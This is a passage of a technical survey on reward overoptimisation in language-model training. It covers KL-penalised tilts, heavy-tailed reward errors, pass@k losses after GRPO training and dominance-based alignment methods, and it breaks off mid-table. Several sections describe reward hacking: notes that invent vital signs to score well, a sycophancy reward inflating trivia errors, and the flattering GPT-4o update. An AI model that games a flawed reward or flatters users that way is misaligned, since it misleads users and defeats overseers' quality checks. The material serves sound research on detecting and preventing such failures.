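The pattern also appears in direct alignment methods, such as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fit the generator to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic function of the divergence.

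Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat training as the choice of a good response from a long list whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed

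**σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),**

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms reflect two limits on selection, one from the divergence and one from the comparisons. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a divergence of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and nothing is known about the rest. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons provide no more information for further optimisation.

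They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons between responses to up to 1,000 user prompts. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied both best-of-n and the exponential tilt to them. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for a line in M.

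The growth is clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain. A line in log M fitted almost as well as one in √log M for the smallest proxy (99.0 per cent), and slightly better after random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the labels had no noise. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37 per cent.

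Aouad and colleagues recommend that the divergence budget grow with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. Best-of-n also uses about 2.3 more units for each tenfold increase in n, so the number of draws could grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Their constructive result guarantees only half as much growth in the budget, so a cautious operator might let n grow with the square root of M.

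These experiments computed the tilt on a fixed pool, so their results concern πR itself and not a training run that might not reach it. They did not test human preferences. They also report average gold scores, and the three-output example shows that an average can rise while the share of usable outputs falls.

### Faults that are rare before training

In the three-output example, a sample of eight outputs from the base generator has an 85 per cent chance of not including the worst output. After training at λ = 0.01, that chance falls to 12 per cent. Human labels on typical base outputs can therefore leave a serious fault in the reward uncorrected.

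Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) tested this with clinical notes in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote notes from consultation transcripts, and a larger Qwen model scored them for completeness. The larger model was instructed to reward documented vital signs, so notes could score well by including plausible readings that nobody had mentioned. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the notes' acceptability in place of physicians.

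Before training, they showed another model eight notes with both sets of ratings and had it rewrite the scoring instructions. In one arm, the eight notes came from the base generator. In the other, they came from a distribution designed to expose faults in the scorer. After 128 updates with DPO, averaged over three runs, the results were:

| | Before training | Notes from the base generator | Notes chosen to expose faults |
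|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Acceptability according to GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The original completeness score rose in both arms, so with corrections based on ordinary notes, the generator's reward increased while its notes became less acceptable. The difference in acceptability between the arms was 0.095 (95 per cent interval 0.049 to 0.150). The reference was a language model, not a physician, which leaves some doubt about how much better the notes were.

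Their method, *envelope sampling*, starts from a set of rewards close to the current one. It assigns each output the highest probability that a tilt on any of these rewards would give that output, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In practice, they draw outputs from a generator trained on the uncorrected reward and keep the less probable ones more often.

The reasoning rests on a bound. Let h be the true reward and r the corrected one. Training on r instead of h reduces the penalised objective, measured with h, by at most

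C × Var(h − r)/(2λ).

The variance is over the distribution of labelled outputs. C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a tilt in the set to its probability under the labelling distribution. If an output is rare under the labelling distribution but training could make it common, C is large and a small measured error is little reassurance. Using the envelope as the labelling distribution makes C as small as possible. The argument assumes that h and r both lie near the current reward, which a developer usually can't check.

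A second experiment isolates the effect of labelling by computing the tilt exactly. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's. Tilting at λ = 0.25 towards a reward for agreement raised its error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent.

Dandapanthula and colleagues then replaced the reward with the truth for every answer they had labelled. After 256 draws, the error rate was 2.1 per cent with the envelope but still above 33 per cent with the base generator, because nearly all the base generator's labels fell on correct answers. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base generator.

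### When extreme errors defeat the penalty

The KL penalty can fail to restrain training if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a generator can then have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence from π0.

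Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the base generator π0, so it exceeds 10,000 once in a hundred million draws. A generator that produces such outputs once in a thousand draws, and otherwise behaves like π0, raises the average reward by at least about 10 at a divergence of about 0.01. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires less divergence. Mean acceptability can change by at most about 0.001, because only one output in a thousand differs.

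Under an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), the same change would require a divergence of about 10, because the generator would have to scale up a far smaller probability to make the extreme outputs equally common.

With heavy tails, the average of exp(r/λ) is infinite for every λ, so there is no πR to compare with π0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility itself is unbounded and light-tailed, average utility grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. They add that independence probably fails in practice.

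A real model has finitely many outputs, so its rewards can't have truly heavy tails, but the result could still be a good approximation if some rewards were very large. Kwa and colleagues looked for such rewards in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and scores for random tokens were ambiguous for one of the reward models. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a model produced the best of these sequences 1 per cent of the time, the divergence would be 13.35 and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

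This evidence against heavy tails comes from only two fairly small reward models, so it doesn't guarantee that others lack them. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that harmful generators with a high objective exist, and training might not find them. A developer can rule out the problem by bounding the reward from above, as the log-sigmoid transformation does. But a bound does not prevent an ordinary reversal. In the three-output example, all the rewards lie between 0.48 and 0.64, and strong optimisation still lowers mean acceptability below its starting value.

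### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its longer account, in passages that Willison (2025) quotes, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

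In Gans's notation, this resembles a fall in α. For his three outputs the rewards are 0.2 + 0.7α, 0.3 + 0.3α and 1 − 0.6α. At α = 0.8 they are 0.76, 0.54 and 0.52. These rewards rank the outputs correctly, and training improves on the base generator for every nondecreasing V at every λ. At α = 0.6 the worst output has the highest reward, so training always makes it more common, even though the outputs and their features have not changed.

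*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem before release, though some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". The company went ahead with the update because *A/B tests*, which compare two versions on real users, gave favourable results. Users who enjoy flattery may approve of it in a test as well as in a rating, so an A/B test can have the same flaw as the reward.

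The case does not show how much effect the new reward had, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published the rewards or how strongly it optimised for them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the problem.

### Staying close to the base generator

When an operator cannot select among outputs after training, Gans recommends a larger λ to limit the damage from a flawed reward. In his example, this works well for mean acceptability, which is 0.824 at λ = 0.1. The worst output then has a probability of less than 4 per cent. But an operator who can use any output with acceptability of at least 0.6 does best with no training at all.

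A larger λ is not always safer either. At α = 0.65, the rewards for the best, middle and worst outputs are 0.655, 0.495 and 0.61, so the worst output ranks second. Weak optimisation makes the worst output more common and the middle one rarer, while strong optimisation replaces both with the best one. The worst output is rarer than under π0 only when λ is below about 0.08. Gans's advice suits rewards that rank the wrong output first, because strong optimisation concentrates probability on the top-ranked output.

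Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. In their reinforcement learning runs, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence from the starting generator but did not measurably change the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Developers who use a penalty or stop early need to know where acceptability peaks, and they cannot find this from the reward. They need people, or a better judge, to label outputs of the partly trained generator. If they track only the average of these labels, they can miss an increase in bad outputs. In the three-output example, stopping at the highest mean acceptability more than triples the frequency of the worst output.

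### Lowering rewards that the data do not support

A developer can also change the reward itself. Conservative, or *pessimistic*, methods lower the scores of outputs with little comparison data. In Gans's example, the worst output makes up 2 per cent of the base generator's outputs, so few labels would cover it. Deducting 0.1 from its reward leaves 0.54, just below 0.55, the average reward of the other two. Because the exponential function is convex, the worst output's multiplier is then below the average multiplier at every λ.

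This small correction restores dominance at every strength of optimisation, although the worst output still gets a higher reward than the middle one. If the rare output were excellent, the same deduction would be harmful, because training would make that output rarer. A pessimistic method avoids unusual bad outputs but also loses some unusual good ones.

Real methods set the deductions by a procedure rather than by hand. In *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) fit the reward model with an added term that penalises a reward in proportion to the highest penalised objective any generator could reach under it, compared with a baseline. Among rewards that explain the comparisons about equally well, this favours one under which a generator gains little by leaving the baseline, which lowers the scores of outputs that the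 baseline seldom produces. Chen and colleagues prove bounds on the remaining error that hold even when some labels are corrupt, and derive a version of DPO that needs no separate reward model. Another approach trains several reward models and discounts outputs on which they disagree, but Chen and colleagues note that this takes much more computation.

If the developer knows what the unwanted feature is, the most direct remedy is to subtract it from the reward. If s and its weight are known exactly, r − (1 − α)s equals αq, which ranks outputs perfectly. For length, Chen and colleagues subtract a fixed amount per token before the tilt. But correcting for one known feature may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but did not stop win rate from eventually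 falling and may have made the fall worse.

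## Whether trained models follow the formula

Theorem 4 is about πR, the exact tilt for each prompt. Developers can only approximate πR, by drawing samples and adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. The trained model can differ from πR even if the reward equals acceptability, and the theorem then does not apply to that model.

### Rare outputs in gradient training

*Policy-gradient* methods sample outputs from the current generator, score them, and change the parameters to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the average with a second network and removes the benefit of changing a token's probability beyond a set limit in each update. GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of outputs to the same prompt, subtracting it from each output's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation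 of the group's rewards.

These methods learn only from outputs they draw, so common outputs affect training more than rare ones. To see the effect, suppose a generator stores one adjustable score for each possible output to a prompt, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Let m be the current mean acceptability. The gradient of m with respect to an output's score is

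π(z)(q(z) − m).

A gradient step therefore barely changes the score of a rare output, even a very good one, whereas strengthening the exact tilt changes every output's score in proportion to q(z), regardless of rarity.

Suppose the base generator produces outputs with acceptabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 with probabilities 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19, so that m is 0.565. At the start of training, their probabilities grow or shrink at these proportional rates:

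| Acceptability | Base probability | Rate under the exact tilt | Rate under gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.335 | −0.013 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | +0.035 | +0.012 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | −0.165 | −0.048 |

Gradient training at first makes the best output rarer, because the middle output's score rises much faster. Mean acceptability still goes up, but an operator who needs an acceptability of 0.9 is worse off. This happens even with a perfect reward, an exact gradient and a single prompt, so a model that stops short of πR may have moved in a direction that harms some operators. With a KL penalty and enough steps, this simple generator would reach the tilt and the harm would disappear. A real network does not have a separate score for each output, so the example shows only that such harm is possible.

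Sampling also limits what a model can learn through GRPO. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92 per cent of the time. All eight rewards are then equal, so the group provides no training signal.

### Dropping or moving the penalty

Developers who train on checkable answers sometimes drop the KL penalty. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed it from their training runs, as in two earlier training recipes, to avoid constraining what the model learned. Without the penalty there is no single optimum, because every generator that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, even if it gives the same correct answer every time. The exact tilt, by contrast, keeps the correct answers to a prompt in their original proportions, because they all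 have the same reward.

Other developers keep the penalty but change the model they measure divergence from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that extending a training run caused a sharp drop in scores on programming problems. In other cases, progress stalled while the divergence jumped. The developers responded by restarting the optimiser and measuring divergence from a more recent model. If each stage of training found the exact optimum, the reset would do no harm, because tilting twice at λ = 0.2 gives the same generator as tilting once at λ = 0.1. But if the model has lost some good outputs before the reset, recovering them afterwards increases the penalty.

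### One set of parameters for every prompt

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. A training step that makes algebraic methods more likely because they solved one problem may also make them more likely on a geometry problem where they fail.

In *ReSI-Math* (2026), further training on a single problem raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on that problem from 11 out of 16 attempts to 16 out of 16. But its success on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 out of 64 attempts to 23 out of 64, and its accuracy on a separate set of problems fell from 78.1 to 75.0 per cent.

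*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that as training progressed, the model assigned lower and lower probability to correct solutions the base model had written for other problems. The paper calls this *negative interference*. Sharing parameters can also help, since a method learned on one problem may solve another. *POPE* (2026) attributes both effects to the same mechanism, which allows transfer between related problems but can hinder learning when problems are unrelated or differ greatly in difficulty. When training combined a hard problem with an unrelated easy one, the model improved on the easy problem and made little progress on the hard one.

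A weaker guarantee still holds with shared parameters. The penalty is zero for π0 and never negative, so any generator with a higher penalised objective than π0 also has a higher average reward. If the reward is acceptability, that generator has higher mean acceptability over the whole mix of prompts. Its acceptability may still be lower on individual prompts, and a higher mean does not imply dominance.

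GRPO may not preserve even this guarantee. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO follow the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the success rate on a problem. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, so changes there count for more. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one problem from 0.90 to 0.99 and lowers it on another from 0.50 to 0.40. The sum of the two arcsine terms rises by 0.24, although average accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

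### A test with checkable answers

Problems in mathematics and programming offer a fairly clean test of whether training follows the formula. If acceptable means correct, a verifier's reward nearly equals acceptability, and the standard stays the same throughout training. When the base generator solves a problem with probability p, the exact tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/λ), so the new success rate is

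**p·exp(1/λ) / (p·exp(1/λ) + 1 − p).**

The formula never gives a success rate below the initial rate p. At λ = 0.2, a success rate of 0.1 per cent becomes 12.9 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent becomes 99.3 per cent.

Researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and each solves a given problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises with p. The exact tilt never lowers p, so it cannot lower this chance for any problem or any k, nor can it lower the average over problems. If average pass@k falls by more than sampling noise can explain, the success rate must have fallen on some problems.

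Pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls. Suppose training changes the success rate on one problem from 0.5 to 0.9 and on another from 0.02 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, but average pass@100 falls from 0.93 to 0.55, because a hundred attempts would usually solve the second problem before training but rarely do so afterward.

A reversal like this is consistent with the welfare inequality in Theorem 4. When every output has an acceptability of 0 or 1, the share of acceptable outputs is pass@1. If pass@1 rises, the new distribution dominates the old one over the whole mix of prompts, and average welfare cannot fall for any nondecreasing V that applies equally to all problems. The reversal shows that dominance fails on some individual prompts. An operator can lose from training if they care most about the problems that became harder, or if they make many attempts and keep a correct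 answer.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue and colleagues compared base models with trained versions at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks. The trained versions came from other researchers, who had used GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts increased. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with images.

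They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and kept 821 others for testing. The percentages of problems solved were:

| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
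| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The results on the training problems are the most relevant to the formula, because the training objective includes only these problems. Pass@256 on them fell by 2.9 points, a net loss of about 58 problems. Even if every problem had a 50% chance of being solved within 256 attempts, the standard error of this difference would be 1.6 points. Most problems are much easier or harder than that, so the actual standard error is probably a good deal smaller. The decline was also steady across all three checkpoints.

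The reversal takes time and does not always occur. After 150 steps, pass@256 on the easier MATH500 benchmark was 97.2 per cent, above the base model's 96.2. By step 450 it had dropped to 95.4. Reinforce++, one of six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, scored about half a point above the base model at k = 256 on both sets of Omni-MATH problems.

Results on individual problems show that trained models can fail to solve problems their base models solved. On AIME24, a competition set of 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved one problem that its base model had not, but failed to solve four that its base model had.

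Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model gave at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. Programming answers must pass a set of tests, which is very hard to do by guessing.

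The sampling settings might explain part of the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and excluded the least likely ones. The formula describes the distribution without these changes, so a trained model may still be able to produce some of the missing solutions. At a higher temperature, chosen to make their outputs about as varied as the base models', the trained models did slightly better at large k but still trailed the base models.

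Restoring a small penalty (λ = 0.001) did not help either. Pass@1 was about the same and pass@128 was much lower. But at this weight the exact tilt would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000). The penalty therefore hardly limits the optimum, and the experiment does not test the effect of a substantial one.

Training also raised the success rate much less than the formula allows. At λ = 0.1, the exact tilt would turn a success rate of 1 in 256 into 99 per cent. Applied to the base model, it would solve roughly two thirds of the training problems on the first attempt, because the base model solved 67.2 per cent of them within 256 attempts. GRPO reached 42.5 per cent. So, among the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model improved less than πR would on some and stopped solving others altogether.

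### Problems gained and problems lost

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training does not give models new reasoning abilities. Later work disputes this, though much of it confirms that some problems become harder for models after training.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the net fall in pass@256 hides real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems without a KL penalty and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A nontrivial fraction of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable as training continued. Some of these changes are noise, because a problem with a constant success rate of 0.2 per cent has a 60 per cent chance of appearing unsolvable in 256 attempts and may then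 appear solvable at the next test.

They blame the losses on continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training cannot raise pass@256 much on that problem, but it can still concentrate probability on a few familiar solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

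An intervention by Chen and colleagues supports this account. They updated the model only on problems it got wrong in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO would skip these problems because all eight attempts receive the same reward. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely without showing the model a correct solution.

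The full method, *Bayesian boundary gating*, weights each problem by how much a higher success rate is expected to raise pass@k, and skips problems where the expected gain is negligible. It matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 was 78.5 per cent, the same as the base model's, and pass@1 rose from 28.5 to 37.1 per cent. GRPO reached a higher pass@1 of 39.6 per cent. Some problems may still have become harder for the model, but the average pass@256 no longer gives evidence of this.

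*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly attributes the decline in pass@128 mainly to the model forgetting problems it could previously solve. Training only on hard problems steadily raised pass@128 on problems the base model could not solve, but when this training continued for long, the model forgot easy problems and pass@1 fell. Changing which problems are used for training can therefore move the losses to other prompts without eliminating them.

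The strongest evidence of new abilities comes from a setting where researchers can check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by known rules, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would exceed this limit. The base model solved none of the 32 held-out problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After long GRPO training, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

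The model improved by learning to combine several valid rewrites into one step. These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations, and the model then reused them on other problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct outputs improved it faster at first, but the gains soon levelled off, partly because the model copied the invalid steps in those outputs. GRPO can discourage such steps because they are more common in failed attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar gain when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. They also cite *ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged training, as evidence that longer training can enable a model to solve problems that its base model failed despite extensive sampling.

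Such gains are consistent with the tilt, because a problem that a model fails 1,024 times may still have a success rate of one in a million, and a small enough λ can make that success common. But the formula cannot explain improvement on held-out problems, which comes from what the network learns on other prompts. Shared parameters can therefore make a trained model better on some problems than a prompt-by-prompt tilt would, and worse than the base model on others. The losses matter more for Theorem 4, because its proof requires that no prompt get worse.

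### Training for dominance directly

A developer can make dominance part of the training objective instead of relying on the tilt. Methods that do this differ in which distributions they compare, and only some of those distributions concern how acceptable the model's outputs are.

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) starts from a fixed set of responses that people chose or rejected. For each response, the method calculates the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. It then trains the model to make the distribution of this number for chosen responses dominate the distribution for rejected ones. A second version, for paired data, compares the trained model's log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one with the reference model's.

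The objective is computed by sorting the values of the chosen responses and those of the rejected ones, then matching the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. The loss is large wherever a chosen value is lower than its match or only slightly above it. Sorting gives the best matching for the convex losses used here, a result from *optimal transport*, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. For example, suppose the chosen responses have values of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0 and the rejected ones 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4. After sorting, the chosen values are higher at every position, so dominance holds, even though the second chosen response (−0.2) has a lower value than the second rejected one (0.3).

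Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite, a 7-billion-parameter model, in this way and report that it ranked highest among models of its size on the AlpacaEval leaderboard at the time. The method also separated chosen from rejected responses more widely than DPO did. But this kind of dominance concerns the probabilities the model assigns to existing responses. If training made every chosen response half as likely and every rejected one a tenth as likely, the condition would hold, but the lost probability would go to outputs nobody had judged. Such dominance therefore does not imply that the model's own outputs improve at every threshold.

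Chittepu and colleagues' method, *Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance* (RAD), is closer to Theorem 4 because it scores outputs that the models generate. A learned cost model rates how harmful each output is, and training compares the costs of outputs sampled from the trained model and the reference model. RAD estimates the quantiles of these costs and uses a smoothed form of optimal transport to obtain gradients. Training maximises a separate helpfulness reward, subject to a constraint on cost. The amounts by which the trained model's cost quantiles fall below the reference model's must add up to a required total, and quantiles where its cost is higher are not counted.

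This constraint does not enforce dominance, because the total excludes quantiles where cost rises. Suppose the reference model's costs are −5 and 5, the trained model's are −30 and 8, and each cost occurs half the time. The total improvement is 12.5, which meets the requirement of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, even though the more harmful half of the outputs has become worse. They show that dominance gives the intended guarantee if such reversals vanish, and say that reversals typically approach zero as training converges.

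RAD was tested on Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings of the quantiles. The cost model classified 55 per cent of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93 per cent after Safe RLHF, which limits average cost. RAD reached 92 per cent with equal weights and 97 per cent in the version weighted towards the most harmful outputs. That version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among the worst outputs, so neither cost distribution dominated the other.

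An independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the methods on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. Against Safe RLHF, equal-weight RAD won 38.0 per cent of comparisons and lost 39.8 per cent, with the rest ties. The version of RAD focused on the worst outputs won 28.6 per cent and lost 24.9 per cent. All versions clearly beat the starting model. RAD's advantage over Safe RLHF thus seems to come from giving more weight to the worst outputs, not from comparing whole distributions.

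Dominance can also protect people who rank outputs differently. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) seek a policy that is at least as good as the initial one for every person. Its average reward must be at least as high as the initial policy's under every reward function consistent with that person's ranking. Moving probability from one output to another preserves this property if nobody ranks the second output below the first.

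The algorithm samples a set of outputs from the initial policy and goes through the rankers in random order. For each ranker, it takes probability from the outputs that every ranker considers worse than this ranker's favourite and gives it to the favourite. It then trains the policy towards the resulting probabilities. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of judges prefer output A and 40 per cent prefer B, no probability would move between the two, so mean acceptability would stay at 0.61 instead of falling to 0.53.

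Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target. Both rankers preferred short routes, but only one also preferred routes that avoided certain regions. To measure dominance, the researchers counted how many of 100 new routes they could pair with different old routes so that the ranker preferred the new one in each pair. Changes in reward are in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward.

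| Method | Reward change, ranker 1 | Reward change, ranker 2 | Dominance, ranker 1 | Dominance, ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of true rewards | +0.843 | −0.404 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| Self-play on preferences | +1.800 | −0.223 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| Dominance for each ranker | +0.620 | +0.438 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

Only the dominance method improved the reward for both, but it gave up some total benefit to do so. Under an equal mixture of the two rewards, it gained 1.090 standard deviations, compared with 1.772 for self-play. Two rankers and a navigation task are very different from a language model with millions of users, where few changes are likely to suit everyone.

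Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to several objectives at once. Their algorithm compares the joint distributions of returns under a candidate policy and the current policy, and minimises the largest violation of dominance. Under some regularity conditions, it reaches a policy that no other policy in the class can dominate by more than a small margin.

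## When the standard of acceptability changes

Theorem 4 compares a trained generator with the base generator under a single standard, even if the trained generator matches πR exactly. After training, the theorem still holds if an operator decides that mistakes are more serious, but it can fail if a regulator changes which answers are acceptable. It also does not cover users who behave differently because the model has improved.

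### A new objective for the same acceptabilities

Suppose an operator who could use any output with acceptability of at least 0.6 now needs at least 0.9. In the three-output example, the share of usable outputs falls from 0.980 to 0.490 under the base generator, and from 0.997 to 0.815 under the generator trained at λ = 0.2. The trained generator's lead grows from 0.017 to 0.325. The operator doesn't need to retrain to keep an advantage here, because dominance means the trained generator does at least as well as the base generator under every nondecreasing V.

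Comparing the share of usable outputs before and after training can hide the advantage of training if the threshold also changed. If the operator tightens the threshold while switching to the trained generator, the share falls from 0.980 to 0.815. The new threshold causes this fall, and without training the share would drop to 0.490.

A new standard can also change acceptability itself without misaligning the old reward. If a stricter policy halves the acceptability of every output, the outputs to each prompt keep the same order, so the old reward is still ordinally aligned. If the new standard changes that order, the old reward becomes misaligned, and dominance depends on the same threshold test as for any other flawed reward, with acceptability measured by the new standard.

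### Several criteria with changing weights

Gans studies changes of order that come from reweighting several criteria, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and compliance with regulations. Each output has a separate acceptability for each criterion, and the reward is their weighted sum,

r_w(z) = w₁q¹(z) + … + w_K q^K(z),

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. Training uses the weights w, and deployment may use different weights w′. For example, if 80 per cent of the people who send a prompt judge answers only by how informative they are and 20 per cent only by how cautious they are, r_w with weights (0.8, 0.2) is the ordinary acceptability of an answer. If more cautious people start sending the same prompt, the weights change.

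Gans's Theorem 5 concerns a prompt with finitely many possible outputs and random deployment weights W. It assumes that one output is the unique best under w, and that a different output is the unique best under some w′ that has a positive probability of occurring. Then, for all sufficiently small λ,

**E[max over z of r_W(z)] > E[r_W(z) for one draw z from πR].**

The left side is the average value for a system that observes the weights and then picks the best output. The proof uses the limit of the tilt. As λ falls, almost all the probability moves to the best output under w, which is not the best under w′.

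Corollary 2 applies this to a single known w′. Gans calls the gap between the best output's value under w′ and the trained generator's average a *capability tax*. Corollary 3 restates the result for named criteria. If helpfulness-heavy and safety-heavy weights have different best outputs, strong training on one set of weights falls short of selecting outputs by the other.

These results compare a single draw from the trained generator with the best of all possible outputs, which heavily favours selection. The tilt keeps every output that the base generator can produce, so a single draw is sometimes inferior at any positive λ, and the restriction to small λ is unnecessary. There is a gap even when the weights do not change (w′ = w), but it shrinks to zero as optimisation gets stronger. It does not shrink to zero when the new weights have a different best output.

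The base generator also has a gap, which may be larger, so a capability tax does not by itself mean that training made things worse than they were with the base generator.

### When new weights make training harmful

The covariance formula for the tilt gives a direct comparison with the base generator. As the strength of optimisation 1/λ increases from zero, average value under the deployment weights initially changes at the rate

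**Cov(r_w′, r_w),**

where the covariance is taken over the base generator's outputs. A small tilt therefore reduces value exactly when the two rewards have negative covariance. (If the covariance is exactly zero, the sign depends on smaller, higher-order effects.) For a tilt of any given strength, the exact test uses exp(r_w/λ) in place of r_w.

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot about a drug dose. The base generator is equally likely to give an exact dose (A), a typical range with a warning (B) or a referral to a pharmacist (C). The hospital trains it at λ = 0.1 with weights of 0.8 on being informative and 0.2 on being cautious.

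| Output | Informative | Cautious | Training reward | Base probability | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.333 | 0.824 |
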